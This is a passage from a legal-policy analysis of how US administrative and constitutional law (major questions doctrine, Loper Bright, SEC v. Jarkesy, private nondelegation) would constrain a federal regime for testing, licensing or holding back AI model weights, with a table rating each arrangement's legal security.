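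Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress to make a decision of great economic and political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a little-used provision to move the country's electricity away from coal. Mark and Scher give this doctrine as one reason an approval system would need a new law.

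Emergency powers are a poor substitute because the main emergency law on foreign commerce excludes "informational materials". Courts relied partly on that exclusion when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A ban on Chinese weights under that law would raise the question of whether weights are informational materials, which is nearly as hard to answer as whether they are speech.

Congress doesn't have to set every test score in a new law. Under *Loper Bright*, it can explicitly give an agency discretion over such details. It must include enough guidance to limit that discretion, and courts have usually been lenient about how much is enough. But Justice Neil Gorsuch urged the Court to be stricter in his separate opinion in *Slaughter*, so listing specific dangers in the law is legally safer than giving a general instruction to block harmful models.

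In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury if the agency wants to fine them, so the SEC has to seek those fines in federal court. An AI agency that wanted to fine the hospital company for skipping a test might have to do the same.

### Which arrangements look secure

| Body and task | Legal position | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
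| Companies, evaluators and hosts testing or refusing models by choice | Secure | Officials don't coerce them |
| Government laboratory testing models by agreement | Secure | Very little |
| Sector regulators setting rules on use | Mostly secure | An existing law covers the product or firm |
| Federal agency requiring tests and confidential results | Probably secure | Congress passes a clear law |
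| SRO proposing tests and standards | Probably secure | An agency can reject or rewrite them |
| Federal agency holding back weights briefly | Contested | Whether weights are speech, how quickly courts can review the hold, and evidence of added risk |
| SRO investigating and penalizing members | Contested | The horseracing cases and the agency's control |
| Commission with protected members licensing releases | Doubtful | *Slaughter* would have to be narrower than it looks |
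| Federal agency banning weights under a general or emergency law | Doubtful | A court finds clear authority in an old law |
| SRO blocking weights with no agency review | Very doubtful | Courts would have to abandon private nondelegation |

The contested arrangements are also the ones with the power to stop the hospital company. Congress could reduce the risk by writing a fallback into the law. If a court decided an SRO couldn't enforce its rules, the supervising agency would take over enforcement the same day, and the tests would stay in force.
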